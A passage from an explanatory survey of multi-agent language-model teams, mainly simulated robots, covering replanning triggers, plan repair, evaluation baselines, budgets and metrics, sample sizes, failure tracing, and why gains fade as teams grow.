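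In a team, replanning calls get slower as the record of what everyone has done grows. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, point out that a few very slow calls can miss a deadline while the average delay and the success rate still look fine. Their controller, BRACE, decides whether to replan and, if so, how many tokens and how much time the call may use. It also removes the less useful parts of the prompt. On a hard set of robot tasks where teams without BRACE failed, teams using it reached 80% success, and 4.6% of calls exceeded the time limit.

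Another policy is to replan only in response to events. *GraphThink* (2026), also a single-agent system, reconsiders its plan after some errors and after finishing part of the task. The model can also keep the existing plan. For a team, the program should also work out whose plans an event affects, because interrupting every agent slows them all down.

| Event | Who needs to reconsider |
|---|---|
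| An action fails | the agent that tried it, and anyone waiting for the result |
| An object has moved or disappeared | agents whose plans include it |
| An agent is delayed or lost | its partners in handovers and joint tasks |
| The goal changes | everyone |
| An agent finishes its job | that agent |
| Nobody has looked at an area for a long time | whoever can search it most cheaply |

The last row is easy to forget because nothing visible happens. A team that replans only in response to events can follow an old plan indefinitely if it stops looking for events.

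### Checking the joint plan before acting

Triggers respond to changes, but some plans are bad from the start. COOP²-Repair, the program that opens temporary channels between agents, tries to find these plans before an agent makes a wasted trip. For example, if agents B and C both plan to get coal but C has no wood pickaxe, C can make one first while B collects stone, and A can keep its plan.

Yang and colleagues report that repair improved task success and reduced violations in both of their worlds and under all three communication arrangements, but required more messages and decision time. Their detailed example is a single run, so it can't be used to estimate the method's average gain.

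The extra time spent on repair is probably worthwhile for a team that is stuck, but risky for one that is making progress, because a team that scores faster gives up more points while it repairs. Three GPT-5.4-mini agents with a leader normally earn about 0.45 points per step, so if repairs took 20 steps, they would lose 9 points, less than the 25 they get for a single piece of coal. Three silent GPT-5.4 agents earn about 8.2 points per step, so they would lose 164 points over the same 20 steps, roughly the value of two diamonds.

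The check also relies on the plans and tools as they are when it runs. If another agent takes the coal a moment later, B and C will still arrive and find none, so a team needs triggers for replanning as well.

### Leaving fast decisions to fixed protocols

Some decisions must be made faster than a language model can respond, and many of them don't need one. *DD-GBP* (2026) coordinates several robot arms without a language model. An arm starts replanning when it gets a new target, predicts a collision soon or detects a new neighbour, and only the affected part of the team recalculates. In a forest fire, a simple rule such as "move away if a neighbouring cell is burning" could override the language model's plan. If lost agents explain CREW-Wildfire's negative results, such a rule might have raised the teams' scores to about the idle team's score, though nobody has tested this. Other software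 may also be better suited to predicting the fire. In the one direct comparison that *AI4Fire* found, a specialised model forecast a fire's heat output better than an agent based on GPT-4.

*Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed protocols with event triggers in a simulated city. Drones and ground robots search a grid of 100 regions, each 250 metres wide, while a fire spreads and 14 groups of people appear at different times and walk through the streets. The robots must escort them to a safe zone before the fire reaches them or a deadline passes. A run lasts 500 steps of 100 seconds, or nearly 14 hours of simulated time.

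One central model, the orchestrator, directs the team in a repeating cycle:

1. The program builds a prompt from the current map, the robots' positions and tasks, and any recent failures. It includes how long ago the robots last observed each region, but not the earlier conversation.
2. The orchestrator hands some drones to a coverage protocol, which keeps sending them to regions in proportion to their importance without further calls to the model. It writes tasks for the other robots and specifies which must come first.
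3. A program rejects tasks that don't exist, unknown regions and circular dependencies, and gives the reasons to the orchestrator for another try.
4. An ordinary assignment program picks the ground robot for each task by travel time.
5. The cycle starts again when a task fails, when something important changes on the map, or when all robots have finished their tasks.

In one run, the drones reported people in two regions at step 34, and a robot set off to escort one group. By step 41 both regions were empty, and a new report placed two people nearby. The orchestrator cancelled the escort, ordered a search around the empty regions, and sent a robot to the new location. Most agents in CREW-Wildfire failed to make this kind of revision.

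For comparison, Mendoza and colleagues rebuilt the main mechanisms of two earlier systems, SPINE-HT and CoMuRoS, in the same simulator. Each version below used Claude Sonnet 5.0 and was run five times.

| Version | People rescued | Average steps to rescue | Model calls | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98% | 102 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Without the coverage protocol | 93% | 82 | 62 | 0.89 |
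| With the full history in the prompt | 83% | 105 | 26 | 1.16 |
| SPINE-HT's mechanisms | 89% | 107 | 34 | 2.40 |
| CoMuRoS's mechanisms | 32.5% | 90 | 14 | 0.45 |

The version based on CoMuRoS replanned after relevant events and failures, but not when robots finished their tasks. It often took drones off the search to escort people, and its written reasoning repeatedly included the claim that no more exploration was necessary because the robots had seen every region once. With fewer robots searching, fewer discoveries triggered a new plan. Mendoza and colleagues left out some of CoMuRoS's features, so the 32.5% is stronger evidence against this combination of triggers than against the original system.

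In the full system, showing the age of observations helped prevent the orchestrator from ending the search too early. In one run, the oldest observation was 202 steps old. The orchestrator put all three drones back on the search, and they found the last group. Without the ages in the prompt, the map looked complete, so the orchestrator gave the drones other work and they did not find that group.

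The short prompt seems to have mattered more than the coverage protocol. Including the full history lowered the rescue rate by 15 points and nearly tripled the number of tokens. A longer history also hurt DynaHMRC's teams when their goal changed. Removing the protocol lowered the rescue rate by five points, or about two people per run, which could be chance with so few runs. Removing it also doubled the number of model calls. The average rescue was quicker without the protocol, but the team didn't necessarily work faster, because the average excludes everyone it failed to rescue.

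Agents that replanned at fixed intervals used the least compute, at 10 calls and 0.14 million tokens, and rescued only slightly fewer people than the full system. But rescues took 137 steps on average, almost an hour longer in simulated time. That delay might be acceptable for a job that isn't urgent, such as tidying a warehouse overnight.

The full system also rescued 92% of people with GPT-5.6 Luna and 97% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Unlike CREW-Wildfire's teams, these robots didn't have to fight the fire, and each step represented 100 seconds, which is usually enough time for a model to answer. The results are good evidence that a team can keep revising its plans for hours, but the experiments didn't test whether it can revise a plan within seconds.

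## Measuring a team and finding the cause of a failure

Suppose a team of three agents finishes 60% of its household tasks. From that number alone, nobody can tell whether three agents did better than one would have, whether their messages helped, or what went wrong in the other 40%. Answering these questions takes comparison runs, a few more measures, and logs detailed enough to replay a failure. A workable procedure is:

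1. Fix the budget and the rules for ending a run before testing anything.
2. Set aside some tasks or maps for adjusting prompts, and use the others only for the final test.
3. Run the team and several simpler comparison teams on the same test maps.
4. At every step, save the state of the world, each agent's view and prompt, the messages, the requested actions and their results.
5. Measure progress and wasted effort as well as success.
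6. Pick some failed runs at random, look for the first mistake that mattered, and replay each run from there with one thing changed.

### Comparison teams

| Compare the team with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| one agent on the same budget | the net effect of adding agents |
| one model that controls all the bodies | the effect of dividing decisions among several models |
| the same agents without messages | the effect of talking |
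| agents that do nothing | what the team gained or lost by acting at all |
| a scripted policy with full information | how much of the task is possible within the budget |
| people with the same information as the agents | how much of the difficulty lies in the task and its interface |

A single agent can't do a task that needs two agents at once, so comparing a team with a single agent only makes sense for tasks that one agent could finish. Tessera and colleagues therefore left joint tasks out of their comparison.

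Running the idle team takes almost no effort and can change how we interpret every other score, as it did when it showed that four team designs made forest fires slightly worse. It is also useful to make just one agent stand still. If the team's score stays the same, that agent added nothing its teammates couldn't replace, even if the log shows it was active.

A scripted policy shows whether a low score is due to the agents or the task. The script that Tessera and colleagues wrote for ALEM follows the same rules about tools, hunger and combat as the language models, but it doesn't have to deal with partial observability or reach agreement. They also adjusted its priorities on the same worlds they later used to score it, which probably raised its score. Even so, that score isn't an upper limit, since the human team scored higher on the hard setting. A second script, limited to what the agents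 can see, would help separate the effect of a limited view from the effect of poor decisions.

Teams that mix different models need a different baseline. Tessera and colleagues used the average of the scores that each model got when playing with copies of itself. All six mixed teams scored below this baseline on coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, although five scored above it on ordinary tasks. Roles also mattered. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after all three models had rotated roles, against a baseline of 11.9%. Each team had only ten runs, so these figures are preliminary.

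### What counts as the same budget

In Liu and colleagues' household simulator, fetching a mug from a closed cabinet can take seven actions: go to the room, walk to the cabinet, open it, grab the mug, go to the target room, walk to the table, and put the mug down. The accompanying table shows how many such errands a team can complete within a shared limit of 60 actions if each agent carries one object at a time.

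| Agents | Actions each | Errands each | Errands in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 30 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 1 | 5 |

Teams of three and five agents do worse here only because their agents have actions left over that they can't use. In the team of five, each agent has five actions left after its first errand, which isn't enough for another. Real agents can carry two objects, so the effect should be weaker for them, but it could still look like a failure of teamwork.

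Longer errands are a more serious problem. If an agent has to check two empty cabinets first, at three actions each, the errand takes 13 actions. None of the five agents can then finish one, while a lone agent could finish four.

If each agent has its own step budget, the total budget grows with the team, which rewards working in parallel even if the agents waste most of their steps. A limit on real time, as in COOP², instead rewards fast models and short conversations and penalises teams whose members wait for the slowest one.

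An evaluation can also give each team the same number of tokens. On parallel tasks, Gemma 4 31B used about 5,400 tokens per step with broadcast messages and 3,600 without, so 60 steps with messages use about as many tokens as 90 steps without. The team with messages had a success rate 11 points higher when both teams had the same number of steps, but its lead might be smaller with equal tokens.

The best budget is whatever is scarce in the real job: actions per robot if batteries run down, real time if there is a deadline, or tokens if the bill matters most. If the log records progress, time and tokens at every step, one set of runs can give rough results for several budgets. The results are rough because agents may plan differently when they know how much of the budget is left. ALEM's prompts, for instance, state the number of remaining steps.

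### Measures beyond the success rate

The completion rate is the average share of subgoals that a team finishes. A team that always places five of six objects has a success rate of 0% and a completion rate of 83%. On the sequential household tasks, two Gemini 3.1 Pro agents had a success rate of 57% and a completion rate of 82%, which means that many of their failed attempts still finished most of the subgoals.

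To measure speed, Liu and colleagues plot the completion rate against the number of actions the team has used and take the area under the curve. Suppose a team with 60 actions finishes four subgoals after 10, 20, 30 and 40 actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, its area is

(50 + 40 + 30 + 20) / (4 × 60) = 0.58

If it had finished them after 40, 45, 50 and 55 actions, the area would have been 0.21, even though it would still have completed everything. Adding an agent can also raise one measure while lowering the other. When GPT-5.4 got a teammate on parallel tasks, its success rate rose from 85% to 90%, but the area fell from 0.79 to 0.73 because the pair made slower progress per action.

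**Division of labour** measures how evenly the agents share the completed subgoals. If agent i completed a share sᵢ of them, then for a team of n agents

division of labour = (1 − Σsᵢ²) / (1 − 1/n)

The value is 0 if one agent did everything and 1 if all did the same amount. If three agents complete 3, 2 and 1 of six subgoals, their shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the squares of these shares add up to 14/36, or 0.39. The value is then (1 − 0.39) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.92.

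| Subgoals completed by each agent | Division of labour |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 1.00 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.92 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 0.75 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 (three subgoals unfinished) | 1.00 |

An even split of the work isn't always a good one. If four objects are in the room where one agent starts, that agent should probably move all four. The formula also counts only finished subgoals, so an agent that spends the whole run searching for objects that others then deliver gets no credit. The team in the last row gets a perfect score with only half the task done. Five agents can't score above 0.63 on a task with two subgoals, because at most two of them can finish one. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing teams of the same size on the same tasks, alongside their completion rates.

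The **conflict rate** is the share of actions that clash, for example because two agents try to grab or open the same object. It fell from 3.6% to 0.8% when two Qwen3.5-9B agents could talk. Conflicts can make up a small share of actions and still occur in many cases. Across all models and team sizes, agents tried to grab the same object at least once in 23% of parallel cases, and the success rate in those cases was 9 percentage points lower. The conflicts may not have caused all of that difference, since longer tasks are harder and also give agents more chances to clash.

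The **handover failure rate** is the share of attempted handovers that fail. When Liu and colleagues removed messages between Qwen3-VL-8B agents, the agents attempted no handovers, so the rate was undefined. The number of attempts should always appear next to this rate and next to COOP²'s requirement violations.

Counting helpful acts can also mislead. In ALEM, GPT-5.4's teams made 49 trades per run and Gemini 3.1 Pro's made 29, but Gemini's teams scored far higher on coordination and revived fallen teammates about twice as often. Trading is easy because agents can do it at any distance, while a joint task requires them to meet.

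### CREW-Wildfire's competency scores

Hyun and colleagues rate their four designs on each skill with a competency score. They label each level with the skills it should require, such as dividing up tasks, spatial reasoning or real-time coordination. A team's score for a skill is its average result over all levels with that label.

The levels first need a common scale from 0 to 1. For levels that reward progress, this is the score divided by the maximum. On fire levels, where teams only lose points, the calculation is

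x = (score − worst) / (0 − worst), scaled score = log(1 + x) / log 2

"Worst" is the idle team's score minus a penalty for losing agents. The logarithm makes small improvements count for more. The table shows the calculation for real-time coordination, with CAMON's published values and the values the same formula gives for an idle team.

| Level | CAMON | Idle team |
|---|---|---|
| Transport firefighters, small | 1.000 | 0 |
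| Transport firefighters, large | 0.833 | 0 |
| Search, rescue and transport | 0 | 0 |
| Find and suppress a fire, with transport | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Full scenario | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.067 |

About 85% of CAMON's score comes from the two transport levels. On the fourth level, CAMON gets 0.281 for matching the result of a team that never moved.

The main weakness is that one level counts towards several skills. All five levels in the table also count towards spatial reasoning and using different agents' abilities, and the last three count towards all six skills that Hyun and colleagues report. If a team's drones never find the fire, all six scores drop, even though the team may have only one problem. In that case, a low score for real-time coordination is not evidence that the agents have trouble acting together.

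Hyun and colleagues left a seventh skill, setting priorities, out of the results because no run involved both an active fire front and civilians in danger. The same reasoning would exclude plan adaptation on the levels where no team affected the fire, but the results still include those levels.

Pairs of levels that differ in a single demand would make the cause of a failure clearer. CREW-Wildfire's rescue levels come close to this, and teams did much worse when they had to search for the civilians. But the search level also has a larger map and a different team, so the search may not account for the whole difference. Running that level again with the civilians' locations in the prompt would show how much of the difference comes from the search.

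### How many runs are enough

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two teams at the usual 5% significance level, each team needs roughly

7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / d²

runs, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two teams' scores. The table applies this to the GPT-5.4 results that Yang and colleagues published for the resource world, which are averages over five runs.

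| Comparison | Average scores | Runs needed per team |
|---|---|---|
| Silent team or leader, 3 agents | 809 ± 406 and 267 ± 174 | about 6 |
| Leader or turn-taking, 3 agents | 267 ± 174 and 182 ± 85 | about 41 |
| 3 or 6 silent agents | 809 ± 406 and 691 ± 304 | about 146 |

Five runs are nearly enough for the first comparison but far too few for the other two. These numbers are estimates because the standard deviations come from only five runs, but a pilot like this is a good way to plan a larger test.

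Comparing success rates also takes many runs. By the same formula, each team needs about 80 trials to detect a rise from 60% to 80%, 200 for a rise from 80% to 90%, and 900 for a rise from 80% to 85%. A team that succeeds in all ten of its runs could still have a true failure rate of about 26%.

Running both teams on the same maps can reduce these numbers considerably, because it removes differences in map difficulty from the comparison. In CREW-Wildfire, scores for extinguishing a known fire varied far more between maps than between CAMON and the idle team. If CAMON trailed the idle team by a similar amount on every map, that would be much better evidence than the averages alone.

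When two teams' success rates are compared, only the tasks that one team completes and the other fails help show which team is better. A team that gains three tasks out of 96 may have won three and lost none, or won 13 and lost 10. Even in the first case, if the teams were equally good, the same team would win all three tasks a quarter of the time by chance.

With a fixed number of runs, it is usually better to test on new maps than to repeat the same one, since ten runs on one map mostly show how the team performs on that map. When many designs have been compared, it is also worth rerunning the best one on maps not used in the comparison, because the top score among twenty equally good designs will overstate how good that design is.

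### Tracing a failure to its cause

Suppose three agents have to collect iron together, and the log shows only two of them beside it. The third may have misread the map, got stuck behind a teammate, taken another job, or never received the message. It may also be running late, or following a plan from before the team changed its target. These problems need different remedies, even though they all lead to the same final score.

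Formatting errors are the first cause to rule out. In ALEM, the program could read an action from only 61% to 64% of Gemma 4 26B's responses, compared with at least 98% for most models. If a response is still unreadable after several retries, the agent does nothing for that step, which can easily be mistaken for indecision or poor timing.

Researchers can often test a single component without running a team. Hyun and colleagues tested their perception module on 100 observations, and a judge model rated its descriptions more accurate than those GPT-4o wrote directly from images. The judge was also GPT-4o, so checking the descriptions against the simulator's records, as described earlier, would be a stronger test.

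Another approach is to remove one component and see which scores change. Tessera and colleagues did this for messages, the scratchpad and reasoning on ALEM's hard setting. Each cell below gives the ordinary-task score, then the coordination score.

| Version | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 13.8% / 17.5% | 7.3% / 8.8% |
| No messages | 11.6% / 5.3% | 8.3% / 3.8% |
| No scratchpad | 13.6% / 13.1% | 8.6% / 8.6% |
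| Less reasoning (Gemini) or none (Gemma) | 10.3% / 9.7% | 4.6% / 5.5% |

Cutting back reasoning clearly hurt both kinds of task, unlike removing messages. The scratchpad seems to have helped only Gemini, perhaps because Gemini used it mostly to plan. About 69% of Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan, compared with 33% of Gemma's. Most of Gemma's notes summarized the current situation.

Removing a component may also understate how much it matters, because another component can do its job. For example, without reasoning, Gemma wrote notes that were about 50% longer, and the share of notes containing words about the future, such as "next" or "then", rose from 37% to 74%.

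Language models can help search long logs for such patterns, but their labels need checking. Tessera and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label 717 pieces of text a second time. Agreement between its two sets of labels ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, depending on the label, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores show only how consistent the model was, and the researchers didn't measure whether people would have chosen the same labels.

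The most direct way to test wha suspected mistake caused a failure is to restart the run from a state saved just before the mistake and correct only that mistake. Models don't always repeat their choices, so the replay needs several attempts with the correction and several without it. If the uncorrected replays also succeed most of the time, the original failure was largely bad luck. The table lists a correction to try for each common symptom.

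| Symptom in the log | Likely cause | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent goes to the wrong object or place, although nothing has moved | perception | Replace its view with a correct list of objects and positions |
| An agent names the right destination but stands still or goes back and forth | movement | Let a joint route planner take it there |
| Two agents do the same job while another job waits | allocation | Assign the jobs by hand and leave the rest unchanged |
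| An agent acts without a fact that a teammate has, or on a false report | messages | Insert the missing fact or delete the false report |
| Enough agents reach the target but act at different steps | timing | Make early agents hold their action, or widen the time window |
| An agent continues towards something that has since moved or disappeared | stale plan | Force a new plan immediately after the change |
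| Agents make steady progress until the run ends | budget too small | Double the budget and change nothing else |

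## Choosing the number of agents, and why gains from two agents do not simply continue

Suppose a job takes one agent 60 minutes and splits evenly among any number of agents. A toy model, with invented numbers, for the minutes that a team of n agents needs is

60/n + n(n − 1)

The first term is the time spent on the work, which the agents split equally and do in parallel. The second term is the time spent on coordination, which is one minute for each of the n(n − 1) readings when every agent broadcasts a message. This rule is pessimistic, because real agents can read at the same time. A less pessimistic rule adds two minutes for every agent after the first, which gives 60/n + 2(n − 1).

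| Agents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes, harsh rule | 60 | 32 | 26 | 27 | 32 | 40 |
| Minutes, mild rule | 60 | 32 | 24 | 21 | 20 | 20 |

The two rules give the same predictions for one and two agents, so an experiment that stops at two agents can't show whether a team of six would need 20 minutes or 40.

The gains would shrink even if coordination took no time. The second agent saves 30 minutes, the third saves 10 and the fourth saves 5. In general, going from n to n + 1 agents saves 60/(n(n + 1)) minutes, but under the harsh rule it also adds 2n minutes of coordination. The third agent therefore shortens the job by 6 minutes, while the fourth lengthens it by 1. The best team size grows slowly with the length of the job. Under the harsh rule, it is four agents for a job of 120 minutes and six for a job of 480.

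The model leaves out tasks that need several agents at once, work that agents can't split, and agents that block each other's paths. Still, it gives a pattern to look for in measured results: a large gain from the second agent, a small one from the third, and then a plateau or a decline.

### One to five agents in the household tests

Liu and colleagues found roughly this shape in their household simulator. Of their fifteen models, they ran only Qwen3-VL-8B and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B with more than two agents. The table covers parallel tasks, and the speed score is the area under the progress curve.

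| Agents | Actions each | Success, 8B | Success, 32B | Speed score, 32B | Success without messages, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35% | 58% | 0.54 | 58% |
| 2 | 30 | 46% | 80% | 0.69 | 58% |
| 3 | 20 | 52% | 83% | 0.66 | 50% |
| 4 | 15 | 47% | 84% | 0.66 | 47% |
| 5 | 12 | 46% | 74% | 0.57 | – |

With the larger model, adding a second agent raised the number of completed tasks, out of 96, by 21. The third agent raised it by three and the fourth by one, but the fifth lowered it by ten. With the smaller model, the second agent raised the number by ten and the third by six, but the fourth lowered it by five and the fifth by one more.

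The rise in success rate is better established than the fall from four agents to five. If teams of four and five were equally good, a gap of ten tasks or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The larger model's results by number of objects also account for only 93 of the 96 five-agent cases. The overall rate seems to count the other three as failures, and excluding them would raise it from 74% to 76%.

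Liu and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to conflicts between agents. With five agents, the larger model's teams had duplicate grabs, where several agents reach for the same object, in 57.4% of cases. In one example, two agents announced in the same round that they would take the wine from the coffee table, and then both tried to. With two agents, the highest rate for any model was 21.9%. Some increase was likely because five agents form ten pairs. If each pair independently had an 8% chance of a duplicate grab during a task, there would be at least one duplicate grab in about 57% of tasks.

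It is less clear that these conflicts caused most of the drop in success. Overall, the success rate was only 9 percentage points lower when agents made duplicate grabs. At that rate, an increase in conflicts from zero to 57.4% would lower success by about five points, half the ten-point drop from four agents to five. But a wasted action may well do more harm when each agent has only 12, so the effect of conflicts may depend on the other possible cause, the small action budget.

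### How much of the fall comes from the budget?

When five agents share 60 actions, each has enough for about one errand, with few left over for searching empty cabinets or going after an object that another agent takes first.

When teams grew from two agents to four, the larger model's success rate fell from 58% to 47% without messages but rose from 80% to 84% with them. Both kinds of team had the same action budget, so the budget alone can't explain the drop. A likely reason is that agents without messages couldn't tell who was doing what.

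Another clue comes from the results by number of objects, shown here for the larger model's talking teams in three groups of roughly 30 tasks each.

| Objects to place | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 82% | 94% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| 4 or 5 | 53% | 81% | 84% | 91% | 77% |
| 6 or 7 | 39% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 57% |

Adding a fifth agent did no visible harm on the smallest tasks, which fits the budget explanation fairly well. With two objects, the team succeeds if any two of its five agents finish an errand in 12 actions. With four objects, nearly all the agents have to finish one, unless one agent carries two objects at once. But more objects also create more chances for agents to clash, so conflicts could produce the same pattern.

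Running five agents with 20 actions each, the same number each agent had in the three-agent team, would separate the two causes. If success returned to 83% or more, that would show that the action budget caused the drop. Liu and colleagues kept the total number of actions fixed in all their comparisons of team size, so for now how much each cause contributed is a matter of judgement. The budget probably explains a good part of the drop at five agents and some of the flattening between two and four.

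### Three agents or six in COOP²

Yang and colleagues limited real time as well as steps, and compared teams of three and six agents in their resource-gathering world. The table shows average scores over five runs. The fifth column is the change divided by its standard error, which measures how much the change would vary by chance. With so few runs, a value between −2 and 2 is very weak evidence of any effect.

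| Model | Arrangement | 3 agents | 6 agents | Change in standard errors | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | silent | 809 | 691 | −0.5 | 8.2 → 9.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | leader | 267 | 230 | −0.3 | 4.0 → 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | turn-taking | 182 | 35 | −3.8 | 3.4 → 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | silent | 147 | 87 | −0.9 | 1.3 → 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | leader | 39 | 142 | +2.5 | 0.5 → 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | turn-taking | 29 | 27 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.2 |
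| Llama-4-Scout | silent | 30 | 33 | +0.4 | 0.5 → 0.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | leader | 24 | 51 | +6.5 | 0.4 → 1.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | turn-taking | 18 | 20 | +0.2 | 0.6 → 1.2 |

The drop in the first row is only half a standard error. Yang and colleagues take it as a sign that more agents are not always better, and suggest that silent agents compete for the same resources. That explanation is reasonable, but so small a drop can't support it. The clearest loss is in the third row, where six GPT-5.4 agents speaking in turn had time for only 21 steps.

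Both clear gains came from weaker models with a leader. GPT-5.4-mini's gain is less impressive than it looks because its three-agent team with a leader did so poorly. Three silent agents running the same model scored 147, so the larger team with a leader only matched a smaller team without one. Llama-4-Scout's six agents with a leader did better than its silent teams of either size, which is the best evidence here for a larger team.

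Every larger team completed fewer steps, but seven of the nine scored more points per step. Six silent GPT-5.4 agents scored 9.9 points per step, so they would have scored about 990 in the 100 steps that the team of three completed. With more time, six agents might therefore have beaten three. They would still have been inefficient, because doubling the team raised the score per step by only about a fifth.

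### Teams without bodies as a control

Agents that only exchange text and files can't block a doorway or walk to the wrong shelf. If their results also get worse as the team grows, the decline can happen without physical bodies.

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 algorithmic tasks. Each agent holds an equal part of the data, and every agent must submit the answer for all of it. Finding the largest number is easy to organise because one agent can collect every agent's local maximum, but sorting all the numbers is much harder because any agent may need data from any other. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three models tested, the share of agents that submitted the right answer fell from 61% with two agents to 18% with 100.

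That drop mixes two causes, because each added agent also brings more data. The researchers therefore gave all the data to a single agent as a comparison. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B:

| Agents (and share of data each) | Collecting tasks, one agent | Collecting tasks, team | All-to-all tasks, one agent | All-to-all tasks, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 82% | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 77% | 51% | 60% | 9% |
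| 50 | 33% | 18% | 27% | 0% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The single agent also got much worse as the data grew, so the larger problem accounts for a good part of the team's decline. But the team also fell further behind the single agent. On the collecting tasks, it lost 15% of the single agent's performance with two agents and 50% with 100. On the all-to-all tasks, the loss rose from 49% to 100%. Teams often organised their messages sensibly and still failed. In 37% of the runs the researchers classified, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough teammates. In one such case, an agent had contacted 28 of 100.

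How the team divides the work makes a large difference. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents on 20 small programming jobs. When the jobs were assigned in advance, the median run was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents picked their own jobs, the median was 0.88, slower than one agent working alone. Agents in these self-organised teams overwrote each other's files, much as two agents in a physical space might grab the same object. They also started jobs whose prerequisites weren't finished and spent whole rounds talking without completing anything. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

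The one advantage of self-organised teams was that a fast agent could pick up jobs a slow one hadn't reached. This meant the team spent less time waiting for its slowest member. But as these teams grew, they used more tokens without getting faster.

The broadest of these studies, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team design with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. Teams gained up to 81% on financial analysis, where agents can study filings and news separately, and lost up to 70% on planning how to craft items in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), describes one planning failure in which a team assigned separate agents to look up a recipe,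 check the inventory and craft the item, while a single agent did the whole job in three turns.

A single agent's performance was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Once one agent succeeded about 45% of the time, adding more agents rarely improved the result. This rule was right for 94% of the model and task combinations in two further sets of programming and command-line tasks. Kim and colleagues call it a practical selection rule and don't claim that it holds everywhere.

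The 45% rule comes from work that did not test embodied tasks, and it doesn't fit the household results well. Twelve of the fifteen models that Liu and colleagues tested succeeded more than 45% of the time alone. Eight of those twelve still did better with a second agent, although two of the eight gained only a single task. The average gain was 3.4 percentage points for all twelve and 4.5 points for the three models below the threshold. A second body may help in ways a second text agent can't, such as by adding another starting position and another pair of hands. A single robot's 50% success rate is therefore not enough reason to rule out a team.

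### Testing the rival explanations

If every agent may need to deal with every other, coordination costs grow roughly with the square of the team while the work to share stays the same, and at some size the costs must win. In the text-only tests, Kim and colleagues fitted the number of reasoning turns with the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They fitted it to teams of up to four, so both figures are extrapolations. In COOP², where the clock runs while agents think and talk, growing costs of this kind are clearly at work.

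In the household tests, however, messages use up none of the 60 actions, so any harm from coordination must have come from conflicts or from models getting confused by longer dialogues. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out dialogue length as a cause in text-only discussions with up to eight agents by adding filler to make the prompt equally long for every team size. On algebra questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. But each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the fall amounts to four answers out of 51.

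The best available general explanation for why gains do not simply continue beyond two agents is that coordination work grows faster than the team, though how fast it grows depends on the design. Agents with assigned jobs have less to negotiate, and the number of reports a leader needs grows only in proportion to the team.

Another possible explanation is poor spatial reasoning. A language model that can barely keep track of one moving body has to track several, each both an obstacle and a possible partner. There is good evidence that models are weak at this. Even GPT-5.4's teams in COOP² often had too few agents beside the target resource, and in the path-finding tests every model's score more than halved between three agents and five. But text-only teams show a similar decline as they grow, and a larger map ruined the results of a bomb-defusal team that kept the same three agents. Poor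 spatial reasoning seems to lower results at every team size, and it probably makes the decline steeper in crowded places.

COOP² allows a rough check of whether space is the main cause, since larger teams should then fall further short of getting agents into place. For GPT-5.4, the average shortfall in the larger teams rose from 0.43 to 0.47 when teams were silent and from 0.36 to 0.43 when they had a leader, but fell from 0.37 to 0.25 when they took turns. These changes are small or inconsistent, although the teams may have attempted different resources at the two sizes.

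Performance may have fallen with more agents because the models were too weak. The household curves come from two mid-range open models, and the larger one peaked at a higher number of agents. In the discussions that Li, Gu and colleagues ran, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters never clearly gained from teammates, while models with about 70 billion gained at first and then declined. If so, the declines are weak evidence about today's models.

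Better models will surely raise the scores, but they may not automatically support larger teams. One reason is that a strong model leaves its teammates less to add. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the number of agents. The weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while peer teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

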